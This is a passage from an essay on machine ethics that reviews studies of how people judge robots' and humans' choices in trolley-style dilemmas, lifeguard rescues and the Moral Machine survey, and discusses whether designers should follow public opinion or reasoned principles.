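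One possible reason is that people excuse the repairman because they can imagine freezing at the switch, but find it harder to imagine what a robot went through. This would explain why, in research by Malle's group, the asymmetry appeared for mechanical-looking robots but not for humanoid ones. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) add in *Innocence over utilitarianism* that when a robot does nothing in an emergency, people wonder why anyone gave it the job.

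Both explanations could hold even if people do not want machines to decide by counting lives. People may accept reluctance to act from humans but not from machines. The CNI model measures this reluctance separately from sensitivity to norms and consequences, so researchers could test the idea by using the model's four versions of each dilemma and asking what a human or a robot should do. If the idea is right, people should favour intervention more for robots than for humans, even when intervening does more harm than good.

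The asymmetry also has limits. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied interactions between humans and autonomous machines. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine.

### The fisherman and the drunk motorboaters

Sundvall and colleagues removed the option of doing nothing. In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water and drift apart. A human or robotic lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. Someone who only counts lives will save the two motorboaters, while someone who thinks the innocent should come first will save the fisherman.

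In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults rated their moral approval of the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot's decision 1.01 points more when it saved the fisherman. The difference for the human lifeguard was 0.31 points, small enough to be due to chance. So people held the robot to a stricter, non-utilitarian standard.

The next two experiments varied the robot. People judged a human-looking android more harshly than the human lifeguard for saving the motorboaters, whether or not the story gave the android a human-like mind. They judged a floating drone more harshly than the lifeguard only when it had such a mind. These results fit poorly with the idea that people excuse an agent more readily when it resembles them, although blame for failing to act at a switch and approval of a rescue may work differently.

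A web survey of about 19,000 people again found a preference for saving the innocent person. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally culpable, people instead favoured the robot that saved the larger number. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the story. But in one of their experiments, where 446 people judged a story with only one motorboater, participants strongly preferred that the lifeguard save the fisherman, and there was no detectable difference between human and robot lifeguards.

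Giving priority to the innocent doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of reasoning. It ignores the number of lives saved, and the people in the water never agreed to it. The closest match is a rule about what people deserve. A designer who read only the trolley studies might build a robot that always saves the larger number, and then find that its choices appalled the public.

### When the programmers come into view

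Most of these stories leave out the person who decides how the robot will behave. Chen and Xie tested whether this omission matters. In August 2025 they gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults, recruited to roughly match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. One group judged the repairman and another judged the robot. A third group judged the robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it. The last group read the same description but judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to switch the train, and whether they should do so.

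| Who participants judged | Switching is permissible | Should switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot alike. The 5.6-point gap in the last column could be due to chance (*p* = 0.143). But when the scenario included the engineers, fewer people thought the robot should switch the train (10.4 points fewer, *p* = 0.008), and fewer still thought the engineers should program it to (13.4 points fewer, *p* = 0.001). Familiarity with AI did not detectably affect these answers.

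Chen and Xie interpret this as a shift towards deontological, rule-based reasoning. Participants' explanations give this interpretation some support. When a language model sorted the explanations by type, it classed 17.3% as deontological among people who judged the plain robot and 26.7% among those who judged the engineers. But in all four groups, most people approved of the sacrifice, and counting lives was the most common reason.

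The size of the shift depends on the comparison. The "should" answers for the programmed robot and the engineers were not significantly lower than those for the repairman (*p* = 0.233 and 0.058). An equally fair reading is therefore that mentioning engineers removed a slight extra willingness to let robots make sacrifices. The permissibility answers are better evidence that people hold the programmed robot to a stricter standard than humans, since it scored 9.3 points below the repairman (*p* = 0.027). But Chen and Xie made ten such comparisons, and only the 13.4-point gap would remain significant after a strict correction for that number.

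They offer two explanations. Some people may accept a tragic exception but object to programming it into a machine as a standing rule. Or people may object to letting a machine make this kind of decision at all, whatever it decides. When participants explained their judgments, the second objection was most common in the group that judged the programmed robot, at 12.4%. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about a mine manager who writes the same policy for human repairmen. People who object to the standing rule should also object to the manager's policy, while people who object only to machines making the decision should not.

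If the first explanation is right, it is awkward for contractualists. Like the campers in the flooding valley, the five miners would all have had reason to agree to the switch before they knew their places. If thinking about a policy led participants to imagine that agreement, approval should have risen when the engineers appeared, but it fell.

Chen and Xie call the wider difficulty the *alignment target problem*. A designer who wants a machine to match people's moral judgments could use their judgments about what a human should do, what a machine should do, or what a programmer should make a machine do, and these can differ. The last seems the most relevant to a designer because it is about the choice she is making. But when the machine later kills someone, many people may hear only that a robot did it. The experiment didn't specify whether the engineers wrote explicit instructions or trained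 the robot on data. People may hold engineers less responsible for behaviour that emerged from training, and many of today's systems get most of their behaviour that way.

### Who should decide, and on what terms

People's opposition to letting machines decide extends beyond trolley problems. In *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found across nine studies that people didn't want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. They objected to who decides, so better rules or more accurate predictions wouldn't resolve the objection.

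The aversion varies with the decision. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) describes research on nurses who are ordered to medicate a patient by force. People accepted this from a human nurse but not from a robot. They accepted either nurse disobeying the order when it would violate the patient's autonomy. This suggests that people give more weight to a patient's refusal when the nurse is a robot.

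People may also care more about fairness when a machine, rather than a person, hands out scarce resources. Chen and Xie cite an experiment by Kneer and Viehoff (2025) in which participants were more likely to think that AI agents should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than to think that humans should. Like the nurse and lifeguard examples, this is evidence against the idea that people generally want machines to be utilitarian.

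In the preprint *Does Contractualism Shape Trust and Perceived Agency in Social Robots?*, participants judged humans and robots that made decisions on utilitarian, deontological or contractualist grounds. They considered the contractualist agents more reliable, more morally trustworthy and more like moral agents than the utilitarian ones. The only reported advantage over deontological agents was in reliability.

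This can be reconciled with the findings of Starr and colleagues, whose participants thought a robot adviser more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended the utilitarian option than when it advised doing nothing. People could trust a robot more for counting lives than for advising inaction, and still more for considering what everyone would accept. But their trust doesn't show that the robot judges well. A robot that explains itself in terms of agreement may sound considerate while guessing badly about what people want.

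### The Moral Machine and equal treatment

The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is the largest attempt to find out what people want from machines in harm dilemmas. Participants saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The survey collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Sundvall and colleagues note that people wanted to save the larger group even when this meant sacrificing the car's passengers.

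Anyone could take part, so the respondents were not a representative sample of any country. A more basic problem is that respondents had to choose one group. In 2020, Bigman and Gray objected that this could hide a preference for treating people equally. When they added equal treatment as an option, many people chose it.

Letting people answer that the car should ignore age can change a survey's results considerably. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that out of 100 people, 60 want the car to ignore age, 30 want it to save the young and 10 want it to save the old. If everyone has to choose between the young and the old, and 48 of the 60 reluctantly choose the young, the survey will record 78 votes for saving the young. The result would be the same if 78 people sincerely wanted the car to save the young.

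A defender of forced choices can reply that the car has to do something. If it can't stop and there is one person on each side of the road, "treat them equally" doesn't settle which way it should steer. Forced choices can also detect indifference, if people with no preference pick each side equally often. In the example, people favoured the young, and one could argue that this preference is exactly what a designer needs to know for cases where the car must choose.

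A self-driving car could treat people equally by, for example, staying in its lane whoever is there or choosing at random, although the earlier coin-toss experiments suggest that people might dislike a lottery once they saw it used. A preference that people show only under pressure is also a poor reason to program a car to consider age. Someone who admits she would save a child over an adult can still object to a company ranking pedestrians by age.

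"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous about whether numbers should count. Taurek thought that giving each person equal concern meant tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. A utilitarian would save the five, and also claims to treat everyone equally because each life counts once. A survey answer favouring equality is therefore clearer evidence that someone rejects weighting lives by sex or status than that they reject counting lives.

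### From common judgment to design

The most practical reason to follow common judgment is that people have to accept the machine. Komatsu and colleagues think trust in future robots will depend on how people morally evaluate the robots' decisions. A rescue robot helps nobody if coastal towns refuse to buy it. This argument gives rules, agreement and outcomes whatever weight the public currently gives them. The argument itself rests on outcomes, and it would support following a popular prejudice just as strongly.

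People also need to predict what a machine will do. This favours rules, because a pedestrian can learn that a car always stays in its lane but can't follow its calculations about lives. A machine that acted on imagined agreement would be predictable only where nearly everyone would imagine the same deal, such as letting an ambulance through. Still, a rule doesn't have to match anyone's moral instincts to be predictable. Driving on either side of the road works equally well if everyone knows which side to use.

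Respect for the people affected is a better moral reason for designers to consider what people want. If a machine may one day have to choose whether to harm someone, that person has a claim to be heard about how it will choose. This mainly supports giving people a real procedure for being heard, and an opinion poll is not enough. Most people who took part in the Moral Machine experiment had no connection to the streets where any particular car will drive, and they were not voting on a policy.

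#### When the answers are biased

In seven studies published in 2019, Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues examined dilemmas in which a driverless car must sacrifice either its passenger or a pedestrian. Participants became more willing to spare the person whose perspective they took. People who answered intuitively were more inclined to sacrifice the passenger than people who deliberated.

If designers averaged such answers, the car's behaviour would depend on how many respondents pictured themselves inside it. This bias is most damaging to outcome-based reasoning, which requires a weight for each person's life. It also affects reasoning from imagined bargains, because a biased person will probably imagine a deal that suits her. A fixed rule that ignores who is in the car offers some protection, though people can also be biased when they choose the rule.

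Surveys can still be useful despite these results. A designer could ask people to answer from behind a veil of ignorance, which brought older and younger people's views on who should get the last ventilator closer together. But calling an answer biased assumes a moral standard. If passengers may reasonably give their own lives extra weight, the shift that Frank and colleagues found is partly a legitimate difference between people in different positions. Where quick and careful answers differ, designers would also need a reason to think the careful ones are better.

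#### Dilemmas as tests

In 2022, the philosopher Travis LaCroix argued that researchers misuse trolley-style dilemmas when they treat them as tests a machine can pass. Philosophers usually invent such cases to find out which features of an act matter, and the most useful cases are often those where thoughtful people disagree. A test needs correct answers, and if researchers use the majority's answers instead, a high score shows only that the machine agrees with the majority.

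In Chen and Xie's data, 78.7% of people asked what a robot should do said it should switch the train, but only 65.3% of those asked what its engineers should program it to do chose switching. A robot that switches the train would therefore score 13 points lower on agreement with people's answers if the second question were used, even though its behaviour would be the same.

Dilemmas also leave out much of what a machine has to get right. The story guarantees that four people will live if the train changes tracks, so it can't test whether an outcome-based machine predicts well. Nobody has time to ask the miners anything, so it can't test whether a machine that relies on agreement asks people when it should, rather than imagining what they would agree to. It also tests a rule only where following it leads to deaths, and ignores the many ordinary days when the same rule prevents an accident.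 LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have proper uses in machine ethics. Designers could, for instance, change one detail at a time to find out what a machine responds to, as psychologists do with people.

#### From what people think to what is right

Even from unbiased answers to realistic cases, designers would learn only what people think. Whether that matters to what a machine should do depends on the moral theory. If the man on the footbridge has a right not to be pushed, he still has it when 90% of people surveyed approve of pushing him, because rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

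For a consequentialist, people's opinions matter because of their effects. Public outrage is a bad result, and so is a safe car that nobody will ride in, so a designer has to take both into account. But she doesn't have to share the outrage, and she may do more good by persuading people to change their minds.

Contractualists have the best reason to care about surveys of what people want from machines, because they judge right and wrong by what people would agree to. But the surveys mostly ask bystanders how somebody should treat strangers, whereas a contractualist wants to know what those strangers would accept if they were informed and no one could bully them. Asking the people at risk would come closer to that.

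#### Principles first, then data

In 2021, Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson proposed a hybrid approach in which designers justify ethical principles by argument and then use data to check whether a machine's plan satisfies them. Their generalization principle requires, roughly, that an agent's reasons for acting still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Applying a principle to a plan produces a *test proposition*, a factual claim that must be true for the plan to be ethical.

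Suppose a driverless taxi is programmed to use the hard shoulder of a motorway whenever it is running late, because that is faster. This plan passes the test only if the shoulder would still be faster if every late vehicle used it. If 50 vehicles a minute are running late and the shoulder jams at 20 a minute, the plan fails and the taxi must stay in its lane, however many people approve of the plan in a survey. A plan that lets only vehicles carrying dying patients use the shoulder passes, because there might be just one an hour.

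The method uses data differently in each kind of reasoning. For rules and outcomes, data supply the facts that the computer at the sluice gate needed, such as whether anyone is in the side channel. For agreement, data can include what people say they want, so surveys become direct evidence again. A hospital that wants to know whether patients would consent to a robot's treatment should ask them. The popularity of a verdict does not make it correct in any of these cases.

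The generalization test is also narrower than the universalization that ordinary people seem to use. It would allow the tour boat owner's motor oil because his own profits were safe, although many participants objected to it. A designer could rule out this case by adding a second principle about everyone's welfare, but she would then need a way to settle conflicts between the two principles. A principle that requires consent would also need an exception, since it would forbid flipping the switch as well as the push.

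The hybrid approach moves the disagreement from particular verdicts to principles. Two companies with identical data could still build machines that behave differently in the same emergency. Suppose further experiments confirm that people object less when a robot uses someone as a means than when a human does. A designer who follows common judgment would relax the rule against using people as a means for her robot. A designer who thinks the rule protects the victim would keep it, because it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a machine decided to use him.
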